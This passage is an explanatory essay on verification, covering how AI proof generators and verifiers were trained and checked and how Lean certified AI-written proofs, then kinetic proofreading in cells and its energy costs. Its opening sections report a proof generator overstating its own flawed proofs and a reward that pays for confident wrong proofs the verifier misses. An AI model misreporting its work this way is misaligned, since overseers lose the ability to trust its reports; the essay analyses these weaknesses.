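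This left a loophole, because a verifier could score a bad proof correctly while criticising a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the critiques and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the first verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it scored proofs as accurately as before. The improvement is less certain than the grades suggest, because the meta-verifier that assigned them also supplied part of the reward.

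The generator needed training of its own. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then changed the reward:

*reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score*

The self-assessment score is high if the generator scores its proof the same as the verifier does and the meta-verifier approves the generator's reasons. The table shows the largest possible reward in several cases.

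| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and still more for a good proof. But "honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so if both models miss a flaw, the generator receives full reward for confidently presenting a bad proof.

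The same risk affects the later training data. As proofs became harder to grade, the researchers had the verifier write many critiques of each one and used the meta-verifier to check the objections. A proof with enough confirmed objections got the lowest score in those critiques, and a proof with none got a 1. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the verifier missed a proof's flaws in every critique, that proof would have entered the training data with a perfect score.

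On competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the model reached 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It usually identified the real faults in the proofs it failed to complete.

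Repeated checks work well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, but add nothing for flaws it never detects. If each of the 64 critiques had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases.

### Sixteen votes at the 2026 Olympiad

A successor system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), shows both effects. It used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one trained further on worked examples, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped the part for self-assessment, and the system used separate verification calls for checking instead.

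The two specially trained versions each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs. To decide which were correct, they used a jury of three models from other companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The discrimination factors below follow from their figures.

| Verifier and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted | Discrimination factor |
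|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 77.2% | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 35.8% | 2.9 |
| Example-trained, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 30.9% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 18.7% | 17 |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 40.6% | 2.4 |

The example-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-trained version rejected six of them. The general model would have rejected only two. Because they were trained differently, the two versions of the same model missed partly different errors. The factor of 17 is imprecise because it depends on just two wrong proofs that were accepted.

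The combined panel rejected more than four fifths of the correct proofs, but this did less damage than one might expect because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision and could still be submitted if the system found nothing better. Accepting a wrong proof, however, could end the search.

No voting rule could have caught the last two errors, because all three versions gave both flawed proofs full marks in all eight of their judgments. One proof had a small formal error. The other rested on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion.

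At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, as did the jury of other companies' models when it graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on the two problems where the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. It also casts some doubt on the results in the table, because the same jury decided which proofs were right.

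### Who checked the proofs of autumn 2026?

Many of the AI-written proofs of October and November 2026 came with code for the proof checker Lean. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics. Its models worked an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined what the Lean code established.

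By his count, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked every main result, though a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is under 1% of those papers, but it counts only the errors people have found so far.

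Code can also state the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received much closer scrutiny. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came out of months of expert-guided work with Claude and that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. No human-readable paper accompanied it. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human experts maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

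| Possible fault | Who or what checked for it |
|---|---|
| Mathlib misstates the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people, on their own machines |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two separately written comparison programs |
| A step is invalid, or a bug in Lean hides the fault | Lean's own checker and several independent ones |

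The mathematician Andrew Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The verdicts came from the proof checkers and did not depend on Claude's confidence in the proof, and other people could repeat the runs. The separately written checkers also mattered because Lean had already had one bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

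A certificate of this kind shows that the theorem is true but not why. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. Studying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could take mathematicians years.

The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case in one respect, because people had already written and vetted its formal statement. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right,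 since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. But no proof checker would detect a mistaken definition that left the theorem provable.

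## How do cells copy more accurately than a single chemical test allows?

A proof checker such as Lean compares symbols exactly, but a cell has to tell right molecules from wrong ones by how well they bind. Because of thermal motion, even a wrong molecule sometimes stays bound for a while. Cells still copy DNA with about one error in a billion bases, partly because of kinetic proofreading, the fuel-driven second test that the ribosome also uses.

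### The limit on binding alone

Suppose that a right and a wrong molecule, equally common, compete for the same site. The right one binds more stably, and Δ is the difference in free energy between the two bound states. Physicists measure Δ in units of kT, roughly the energy that thermal motion gives a molecule at temperature T. At equilibrium:

*wrong molecules bound ÷ right molecules bound = e^(−Δ)*

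This ratio is the passive error rate. An error rate of 1 in 100 requires a Δ of 4.6, 1 in 10,000 requires 9.2, and 1 in a billion requires 20.7.

Competing molecules in a cell are often too similar for a single chemical test to distinguish them accurately enough. Cao and Liang (2024), in *Stochastic thermodynamics for biological functions*, estimate that binding differences alone would give an error rate of about 1 in 100 for protein synthesis and 1 in 10,000 for DNA replication. Mukherjee, Sengar and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network*, report measured rates of about 1 in 10,000 for protein synthesis and 1 in a billion for DNA replication. The estimates for binding alone are rough (Koslover and colleagues put the ribosome's at more than 5%), but the measured rates are lower by a factor of at least 100 for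 protein synthesis and about 100,000 for DNA replication.

Adding steps to the reaction doesn't by itself make copying more accurate. Ehrenberg and Blomberg (1980), in *Thermodynamic Constraints on Kinetic Proofreading in Biosynthetic Pathways*, proved this for a chain of any length. Each step slows the flow of molecules the way a resistor slows a current, and the resistances add up. If each step resists wrong molecules at most 100 times as strongly as right ones, so does a chain of ten steps, because the chain's discrimination factor is an average of the steps' factors, not their product. Side exits, through which the enzyme could discard molecules along the way, don't raise this limit either if the fuel is in equilibrium with its waste products.

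The estimates of Δ may also be too low. In experiments with pairs of carrier molecules, matching and mismatching triplets of bases differed too little in binding to explain the accuracy of translation. But Ehrenberg and Blomberg acknowledge that an enzyme might hold the molecules in a way that makes the difference larger. A larger difference would raise the limit on accuracy but not remove it.

### Hopfield and Ninio's scheme

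In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield described a way past the limit in *Kinetic Proofreading*. Jacques Ninio published the same principle independently in 1975. The scheme has four steps:

1. A molecule binds to the recognition site. Right and wrong molecules arrive about equally often, but wrong ones fall off sooner.
2. If the molecule is still there, the enzyme uses fuel to move it into a second bound state. The fuel is usually ATP or GTP, which release energy when they lose phosphate groups. This step almost never runs backwards.
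3. The molecule may now fall off through a separate exit. Wrong ones again do so sooner.
4. If the molecule is still there, the enzyme builds it into the product.

In both bound states there is a race between falling off and moving on. Suppose that wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones, which corresponds to a Δ of 4.6. Let the right molecule's rate of falling off be 1, and let *m* be the rate of moving on. A right molecule then moves on with probability *m* ÷ (*m* + 1) and a wrong one with probability *m* ÷ (*m* + 100). Dividing the first by the second gives the discrimination factor:

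*discrimination factor of one test = (m + 100) ÷ (m + 1)*

If both tests have the same rates, the factor for the whole scheme is the square of this.

| Rate of moving on, *m* | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 2,550 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 8,281 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9,805 |

The tests remove few wrong molecules if the enzyme moves on before they have time to fall off. As the enzyme moves on more slowly, each test comes closer to reducing errors by a factor of 100, and the two together by 10,000, but more of the right molecules are lost too. The error rate therefore approaches, but does not reach, the square of the passive error rate. With *n* proofreading steps after the initial binding, Cao and Liang give the limit as e^(−(n+1)Δ). At this limit, one proofreading step makes an energy difference of 4.6 kT as effective as a difference of 9.2 kT would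 be in a single test.

### Why the scheme has to run one way

If the driven step could easily run backwards, molecules would move back and forth between the two bound states until the states reached equilibrium. The ratio of wrong to right molecules would then be the same in both, so the enzyme would in effect have one bound state and one test.

Molecules must also be able to leave through the exit but not enter through it. Any that entered would reach the second state without passing the first test, and even a small leak would raise the error rate substantially. Suppose 100 right molecules and one wrong one reach the second state by the proper route, and one more of each enters through the exit. The second state has then received 101 right molecules and two wrong ones, so a leak of about 1% has nearly doubled the error rate.

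Fuel prevents both problems if the cell keeps much more of it than there would be at equilibrium. Ehrenberg and Blomberg estimate that the ratio of fuel to waste products in a living cell is about 10 billion times its equilibrium value for the ATP reaction that loads amino acids onto their carriers, and about 10 million times for the GTP reaction on the ribosome. At such ratios the reverse reactions are rare. If the fuel ran down to equilibrium, the enzyme could still go through all four steps, but would select no more accurately than by binding alone.

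### The same test with fresh noise

The fuel does not make the enzyme better at recognising the right molecule. Hopfield's abstract describes the reaction as "strongly but nonspecifically driven", meaning that the fuel pushes right and wrong molecules forward alike. In *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading*, Li and Chou (2024) likewise point out that the driven steps need not distinguish right from wrong. They only have to delay the final product, so that wrong molecules have more time to fall off.

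The same binding difference can be used again because the thermal noise in each test is independent. A wrong molecule passes the first test if no collision happens to knock it loose. After the driven step, it is as likely to fall off in the next instant as it was when it arrived, so its chance of passing both tests is the product of its chances of passing each. Repeating Freivalds' test with a new random vector each time multiplies the chances of passing in the same way.

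The driven step also serves as a record. The enzyme uses fuel to change the state of the complex, and the new state shows that the molecule has passed the first test. Without that change, a molecule that had just bound would look the same as one that had held on for some time. Li and Chou compare this to a clock that tracks the time since binding.

They study the case of many small driven steps, which together amount to a fixed delay. Only molecules that stay bound throughout the delay become part of the product. If right molecules fall off at rate *a*, wrong ones at rate *b*, and the delay is *t*, then:

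*discrimination factor = e^((b − a)t)*

Suppose that right molecules fall off on average once per second and wrong ones three times per second. At equilibrium, this difference favors the right molecules by a factor of only 3. After a two-second delay, 13.5% of the right molecules and 0.25% of the wrong ones are still bound, a ratio of about 55.

The delay could even come from distance. *Proofreading through spatial gradients* (Galstyan, Husain and colleagues, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which an enzyme picks up molecules in one part of the cell but can complete the reaction only in another. Wrong molecules tend to fall off on the way. The enzyme needs no special site for burning fuel, but the cell has to use energy to keep the molecules concentrated at the starting end. If they spread evenly, wrong ones could bind close to where the reaction completes, and the advantage would disappear.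 The researchers suggest that experiments could easily miss this mechanism because a test tube lacks these concentration gradients.

### Counting fuel in 1976

Chemists can check this scheme by measuring how much fuel an enzyme uses per finished product. If the enzyme uses fuel on each molecule before the final test, it should use far more per finished product when it works with the wrong molecule, because it discards most of those molecules after using fuel on them. An enzyme with only one test would use the same amount for either.

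Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, tested for kinetic proofreading in the enzyme that loads the amino acid isoleucine onto its carrier, a transfer RNA. The enzyme has to reject valine, which is smaller than isoleucine by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens. Linus Pauling had argued in 1958 that such an enzyme could hardly keep its errors below a few percent.

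The enzyme also removes amino acids from carriers it has already loaded, especially when the amino acid is wrong, and reloading them would use more ATP. So the researchers added a protein called Tu, which binds loaded carriers and protects them. Without Tu, they could not detect any carriers loaded with valine. With Tu and plenty of ATP, about 20% of the carriers held valine after half an hour.

They then measured ATP use at a lower ATP concentration. Isoleucine loading was practically complete within a minute and used 1.5 ATP molecules per loaded carrier. Valine reached only about 1% of the carriers in half an hour, but the enzyme kept using ATP throughout, at 270 molecules per loaded carrier. Doubling the amount of Tu made no difference, which suggests that stripping and reloading did not cause the high ATP use with valine.

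Two thirds of the isoleucine that got past the fuel-driven step ended up on a carrier, compared with one part in 270 of the valine. The proofreading step therefore favoured isoleucine by a factor of 180. Earlier measurements had given a factor of about 100 for the steps before it. Multiplying the two gives one error in 18,000. In living cells, valine replaces isoleucine at about 3 of every 10,000 positions, so loading at this accuracy would explain only a small part of the observed errors.

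Later work on this enzyme suggests that it uses two separate differences, although the similarity of the two factors seems to support the idea that it uses one difference twice. Fersht (1977), in *Editing Mechanisms in Protein Synthesis*, found that the enzyme bound isoleucine about 109 times as tightly as valine, which agrees with the first factor. But the enzyme also cut valine off most of the wrongly loaded carriers at a rate of 10 per second, and isoleucine off rightly loaded ones at only 0.014 per second. These rates differ by a factor of about 700, and they measure how fast a chemical reaction runs, not how soon a molecule falls off.

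Fersht concluded that Hopfield's scheme did not fit the data, but neither did a simple alternative in which the enzyme loads valine onto carriers and then cuts it off. At the measured rates, roughly a tenth of the valine should have been on carriers at the peak, but he found less than 1%. He suggested that the enzyme might cut faster in the middle of the reaction, or might destroy most of the valine compound before loading it.

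Crystal structures later showed that the enzyme has a separate editing site, about three nanometres from the site where it loads the amino acid. Santra and Bagchi (2013), in *Kinetic Proofreading at Single Molecular Level*, argue from this that the enzyme loads the valine, moves it to the editing site and cuts it off there. Their model gives factors of about 180 before editing and 433 for editing, which multiply to about 78,000.

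The 1976 fuel count is therefore strong evidence that the enzyme uses fuel on wrong molecules and then discards them. The editing site probably applies a different test, though, so the count is only weak evidence that a cell can use the same test twice.

### On the ribosome

The ribosome is closer to the original scheme. Each loaded carrier arrives with Tu and a molecule of GTP. If the carrier's three recognition bases match the next three bases of the message, the carrier tends to stay. The ribosome then triggers Tu to split the GTP, and Tu detaches, but the carrier can still fall off before its amino acid joins the chain. A carrier that falls off cannot easily return by the same route, because carriers normally enter with Tu and fresh GTP. Both tests, before and after the GTP is split, use the pairing between the carrier and the message.

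Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2009) give a binding ratio of wrong to right carriers of about 1 in 100 and an observed error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Squaring the first number gives the second, so one proofreading step would be just enough to explain the error rate. The match is consistent with proofreading, but both numbers are rough, and a single test with a larger binding difference could give the same error rate.

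Fuel use is better evidence of proofreading. Hopfield reports in *The energy relay* (1980) that researchers had identified proofreading in parts of both DNA and protein synthesis by its disproportionate use of fuel or building blocks. The same paper describes a different proofreading scheme that would lack this sign. High fuel use on wrong molecules is therefore good evidence of proofreading, but normal fuel use does not rule it out.

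The ribosome checks the carrier, not the amino acid attached to it. If a carrier for isoleucine holds valine, it can pass both of the ribosome's tests and still put the wrong amino acid in the protein. Hopfield and colleagues estimated that once the loading enzyme released a wrongly loaded carrier, the wrong amino acid had a better than even chance of ending up in a protein. More proofreading on the ribosome would not help, so the loading enzyme has to catch these errors.

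### A proofreader built from DNA strands

Natural enzymes have a long evolutionary history and many parts, which makes it hard to isolate what proofreading adds. Mukherjee and colleagues instead built a small proofreading network from short strands of DNA, with no enzymes. To their knowledge, it was the first engineered from scratch.

A recognition strand in the network must select the right strand from three candidates. The right candidate matches it at every base of a short binding region, and each of the two wrong candidates has a mismatch at one base. All three start out attached to a blocker strand. The recognition strand binds a candidate and displaces the blocker, which happens faster for the right candidate. Then either a partner strand joins the candidate to form the finished product, or a "proofreader" strand pulls the candidate off and turns it into waste. A mismatched candidate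 binds less tightly, so the proofreader should remove it sooner. The fuel is a large supply of proofreader strands.

The researchers tried three proofreaders that differed in how strongly they bound the candidates. They ran the reaction separately for each candidate and compared the amounts of product after three days. The table gives the yield from the right candidate divided by the yield from each wrong one.

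| Proofreader | Right ÷ first wrong candidate | Right ÷ second wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Strongest binding | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| Intermediate | 2.71 | 3.91 |

Without a proofreader, the wrong candidates reacted more slowly than the right one but eventually caught up. The strongest proofreader improved the discrimination factor 3.4-fold for one wrong candidate and 4.6-fold for the other. The weakest proofreader, which is not in the table, did not work, probably because it was too slow to remove wrong candidates before they became product. In a mixture of all three candidates, the two stronger proofreaders again suppressed the wrong products.

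A control experiment shows why candidates have to leave by a different route from the one they bind by. The researchers added a large excess of blocker strands in place of proofreaders. The blockers also pulled candidates off the recognition strand, but they removed wrong ones hardly any faster than right ones, and the wrong products still formed in the end. Removal by a blocker is the binding step in reverse, so it belongs to the same equilibrium as the first test and doesn't add a second test.

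The network does not show that proofreading squares the error rate. In Hopfield's scheme, a rejected molecule returns to the solution and can enter the reaction again. In this network, the proofreader traps it permanently, which helps keep the level of wrong products low even after days. The proofreader that worked best in the full network had distinguished least between right and wrong molecules when the researchers tested the removal step alone, and they call its apparent mechanism "a little unexpected".

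They also used the principle to detect single-base changes in a strand of DNA. Without a proofreader, the final signal from the right strand was typically 1 to 1.7 times as strong as the signal from altered strands. With a proofreader, it was about 3 to 7 times as strong.

### Three layers in DNA replication

Cells copy DNA more accurately than they make proteins, and they use more kinds of checks to do so. DNA has two strands, and each base on one pairs with a particular base on the other, A with T and G with C. To copy DNA, the cell separates the strands and uses each as a template. An enzyme called DNA polymerase moves along each template and adds the matching bases to a new strand one at a time.

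The polymerase first selects a base. A wrong base pairs weakly with the template, and the pair has the wrong shape, which makes it harder for the polymerase to close around it and complete the reaction. Because the polymerase fits tightly around a correct pair, selection can be somewhat more accurate than the pairing energies alone would allow.

If the polymerase adds a wrong base, the end of the new strand pairs badly with the template and tends to come loose. Many polymerases have a second site that cuts off the last base when the loose end reaches it, and the polymerase can then add another. The building block arrived with three phosphate groups and leaves with only one, so it cannot rejoin the strand by the route it left. The cell would have to use more energy to make it usable again. This editing therefore has the discard branch and the one-way exit that kinetic proofreading requires,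 although the cutting happens at a separate site with its own chemistry.

After the polymerase moves on, mismatch repair corrects most of the wrong bases that survived both steps. Repair proteins find the distortion that a mismatched pair causes in the double strand and remove a stretch of one strand around it. A polymerase then fills the gap.

Textbooks commonly give round figures like these for the three layers:

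| Layer | Improvement | Errors left per base copied |
|---|---|---|
| Base selection | starting point | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Editing by the polymerase | about 100-fold | about 1 in 10 million |
| Mismatch repair | about 100-fold or more | about 1 in a billion |

Each human daughter cell receives about 6 billion newly copied bases. With selection alone, about 60,000 would be wrong. Editing reduces the number of errors to about 600, and mismatch repair reduces it to about six.

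The actual factors depend on the organism, the polymerase and the kind of mismatch, and estimates have differed. In 1976 Hopfield and colleagues put the error rate without repair after replication at 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion, which would leave far fewer errors for mismatch repair to correct. Editing clearly matters, however. Colorectal tumours in which one of the main polymerases has lost the ability to edit can carry more than 100 mutations per million bases.

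### Knowing which strand to trust

Suppose repair proteins find a G opposite a T. The T is wrong if the original pair was G and C, and the G is wrong if it was A and T. Both are ordinary DNA bases, and the mismatch looks the same either way. In the terms used earlier for language models, the cell has detected an error but has not located it.

Mismatch repair reduces mutations only because the repair proteins can identify the template strand. Even if they found every mismatch, correcting a strand at random would leave half of the descendants with the mutation on average, the same as no repair. Without repair, the two strands separate at the next round of copying and produce one correct DNA molecule and one incorrect one. With random repair, both molecules would be correct half the time and both incorrect the other half.

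The polymerase's own editing site corrects the new strand because it acts on the end that the polymerase is building. Mismatch repair comes later and needs a sign of which strand is new. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to its DNA at each GATC sequence. A new strand lacks these tags for a short time after copying, and during that time the repair proteins cut the untagged strand. Human cells use other signs, including breaks that remain in the new strand until the cell joins its pieces. Both kinds of sign are temporary, so a mismatch that survives too long becomes much harder to repair correctly.

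Selection, editing and mismatch repair all compare the new strand with the template, so none of them can detect an error in the template itself. For example, the base C sometimes loses a chemical group and becomes uracil, which pairs with A instead of G. If the polymerase copies the uracil, it adds an A, which passes selection and editing because it pairs well and leaves no mismatch to repair. Cells have a separate enzyme that removes uracil from DNA. It doesn't need to compare the strands, because uracil is not one of DNA's normal bases. It has to act before the polymerase arrives, while the opposite strand still has the G needed to restore the C.

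## What does the extra accuracy cost a cell?

Proofreading uses fuel, takes time and discards some correct molecules. If a molecule falls off after the enzyme has used fuel on it, the result is a futile cycle, a round of proofreading that adds nothing to the product. When the lost molecule is a correct one, the enzyme also has to wait for another. The size of these losses depends mostly on how close the enzyme comes to the lowest error rate it can reach.

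### The ribosome's bill

Koslover and colleagues calculate these costs for a simplified ribosome. In their model, *g* wrong carriers compete with each right one. Wrong carriers bind less tightly than right ones, by Δ₁ in the first test, before the ribosome splits GTP, and by Δ₂ in the second, afterward. The formulas are simplest when the ribosome splits GTP slowly, because wrong carriers then have plenty of time to fall off during the first test.

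Let *x* be the rate at which right carriers fall off in the second test, divided by the rate at which the ribosome adds their amino acids to the chain. With the error measured as wrong amino acids per right one, the results can be written as:

*error = g × e^(−Δ₁) × (1 + x) ÷ (1 + x × e^(Δ₂))*

*futile cycles per amino acid = x × (1 + error × e^(Δ₂)) ÷ (1 + error)*

The second formula follows from counting discarded carriers. The ribosome discards *x* right carriers for every right amino acid it adds. Wrong carriers fall off e^(Δ₂) times as fast, so it discards *x* · e^(Δ₂) of them for every wrong amino acid it adds.

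Koslover and colleagues estimate from published measurements that *g* is about 4, Δ₁ about 4 kT and Δ₂ about 8 kT. The passive error rate is then 4 × e^(−4), or 7.3%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a protein of 300 amino acids contains no errors.

| *x* | Error | Right carriers discarded per amino acid | Wrong carriers discarded per amino acid | Futile cycles per amino acid | Flawless proteins |
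|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | practically none |
| 0.01 | 0.24% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.027% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.0049% | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 0.0027% | 10 | 0.81 | 10.8 | 99.2% |

Most of the accuracy takes little fuel. The first 0.08 futile cycles per amino acid reduce errors 30-fold. Going from the fourth row to the fifth takes almost ten more futile cycles per amino acid and removes less than half of the remaining errors. The ribosome's error rate could not fall below about 0.0025%, however much fuel it used.

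GTP use rises so steeply because the ribosome increasingly discards correct carriers after using a GTP on each one. The share of discarded carriers that are correct rises from just over one in ten at *x* = 0.01 to more than nine in ten at *x* = 10.

Extra accuracy also takes time. If splitting GTP is the slowest step, the time per amino acid is roughly proportional to the number of GTPs used, including the one for the successful attempt. That number rises from 1.08 at *x* = 0.01 to 11.8 at *x* = 10, so the ribosome would take about eleven times as long at *x* = 10.

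If a protein with even one error were useless, a cell would use about 670 GTPs for each flawless protein of 300 amino acids at *x* = 0.01, 380 at 0.1, 650 at 1 and 3,570 at 10, including the GTPs used on failed proteins. The best of these settings is *x* = 0.1, and more proofreading would waste fuel even in a cell that needed perfect proteins. The optimum would shift in a real cell. Many proteins work despite an error, which favours less proofreading, but the cell also uses other fuel on each amino acid, so each failed protein wastes more fuel, which favours more proofreading.

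Koslover and colleagues estimate that a real ribosome goes through roughly 0.1 futile cycles per amino acid and has an error rate about ten times the model's minimum. This places it in the part of the table with few futile cycles. However, they chose the model to show the principle, and it leaves out several steps of the real reaction.

### Why a free first test saves fuel

The first test uses no fuel, because carriers bind and fall off again. It still removes most of the wrong carriers, so about 93% of those that reach the second test are correct.

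Without this filter, four wrong carriers would reach the second test for every right one. At *x* = 0.1, the ribosome would then go through 4.4 futile cycles per amino acid instead of 0.18. Its error rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.027%.

Koslover and colleagues also studied a version of the model in which every step except the last can run backwards. The filter fails if the fuel drives the reaction so weakly that most carriers enter through the exit, or so strongly that wrong carriers have no time to fall off. Between these extremes, a stronger drive does not change the error rate.

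By one estimate, 10 to 20 kT of energy per amino acid is enough to get close to the minimum error when right and wrong carriers differ by a few hydrogen bonds. *Thermodynamics of Error Correction* (Sartori and Pigolotti, 2015) estimates that a cell gets about 20 kT from one GTP.

### What the second law allows

Physicists have also looked for limits that apply to any copying enzyme. An early analysis, *Dissipation-error tradeoff in proofreading* (Bennett, 1979), treats the copy as a chain that grows by one unit in a single reaction step. *Thermodynamics of accuracy in kinetic proofreading* (Rao and Peliti, 2015) explains how Bennett's scheme differs from Hopfield's. In Hopfield's scheme, the enzyme holds wrong molecules less tightly, and this discrimination works best when copying is slow and close to equilibrium. In Bennett's, wrong molecules react more slowly because they face a higher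 energy barrier on the way in. This difference has its full effect when copying is fast and far from equilibrium.

Speed and accuracy conflict in only some copying schemes. An enzyme that relies on barriers can become more accurate by going faster, although it also uses more energy.

Sartori and Pigolotti derived a limit on proofreading from the second law of thermodynamics. If *E* is the energy, in units of kT, that drives the removal of a molecule, then:

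*error rate ≥ equilibrium error rate × e^(−E)*

To reduce errors 100-fold, an enzyme needs an *E* of at least 4.6. One GTP supplies about 20, which in principle allows a reduction of several hundred million-fold. Proofreading on the ribosome reduces errors far less than that, so something other than the energy supply must limit its accuracy. In the proofreading model Sartori and Pigolotti analyzed, the error rate at first follows the bound as the energy increases, then levels off at a minimum set by how well the enzyme distinguishes right substrates from wrong ones.

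The bound holds for any arrangement of intermediate steps, but it assumes that copying has settled into a steady state, that errors at different positions are independent, and that proofreading removes more wrong molecules than it adds. It also assumes that earlier errors don't affect what the enzyme does next, but some enzymes back up and recopy a whole stretch that contains many errors.

Repeated tests also take time. Murugan, Huse and Leibler studied networks with several proofreading loops in *Speed, dissipation, and error in kinetic proofreading* (2012). According to Rao and Peliti, the study found a previously unnoticed regime in Hopfield's own scheme that combines high accuracy with high speed. *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (2017) notes that the 2012 analysis simplified where in the network energy is spent.

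Murugan and colleagues also compared proofreading with the growth of microtubules, protein fibres in the cell that lengthen gradually and then suddenly collapse. Similarly, a molecule that passes several tests and then falls off loses all its progress. Koslover and colleagues report that the time to finish grows exponentially with the number of steps if a molecule is more likely to be sent back than to advance, and only proportionally otherwise.

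Going slower can even increase errors. *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* (2017) simulated the proofreading that immune cells may use to recognise foreign molecules, and allowed some molecules to skip the early tests. The error rate rose sharply at very low speeds. Skipping that hardly matters in a fast system can become the main way molecules get through when the full series of tests is slow enough.

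### The cheapest way to reach an error rate

The second-law bound leaves open how much fuel a particular scheme needs. Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2022), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, found the exact minimum for Hopfield's scheme. If each test has the same greatest possible discrimination factor *D*, and the error rate is ε, then:

*fewest futile cycles per product = (1 − ε²D²) ÷ [(1 + ε) × (εD² − 1)]*

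For *D* = 100, an error rate of 1 in 100 needs no futile cycles. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 needs 0.11 per product, 1 in 5,000 needs 1.0, and 1 in 9,000 needs 9. The number becomes infinite at 1 in 10,000, the square of the passive error rate. The enzyme reaches the minimum only if the first test runs to equilibrium and the later steps are driven almost entirely forwards.

Adding a proofreading step can require far fewer futile cycles than pushing one step to its limit. By Yu and colleagues' formula for schemes with several steps, a second step with the same discrimination factor would reduce the futile cycles needed to reach an error rate of 1 in 5,000 from 1.0 to about 0.15. A third would reduce them only to about 0.10. They suggest that these diminishing returns may explain why schemes with many proofreading steps are rare in nature. An enzyme may also need an extra site or shape for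 each step.

Their calculation leaves out speed, which they treat as separately adjustable. Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti (2022), in *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading*, object that this removes a real trade-off. They fixed the rate at which molecules arrive, since diffusion limits it, and used a computer search to find the Pareto front, the set of designs in which speed, error or energy use can improve only if one of the others gets worse.

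More steps again lowered errors at the same speed or energy use, but speed fell steeply near the minimum error. In Hopfield's original scheme, halving the gap between the error and its minimum would cut the speed to about a quarter and double the energy use. With five successive bound states instead of two, the same halving would make copying about 32 times slower and increase energy use about 16-fold.

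These results come from simulations of one family of models. In these models, the enzyme gets its energy from a single fuel molecule and can divide that energy among the steps. Right and wrong molecules differ only in how soon they fall off. Real ribosomes also react faster to right carriers than to wrong ones, and Chiuchiu and colleagues say this could complicate the results.

### When proofreading saves time

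Correcting an error can take less time than leaving it in place. After a DNA polymerase adds a wrong base, it may stall before adding the next base. *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (2026) gives formulas for a model with such stalls.

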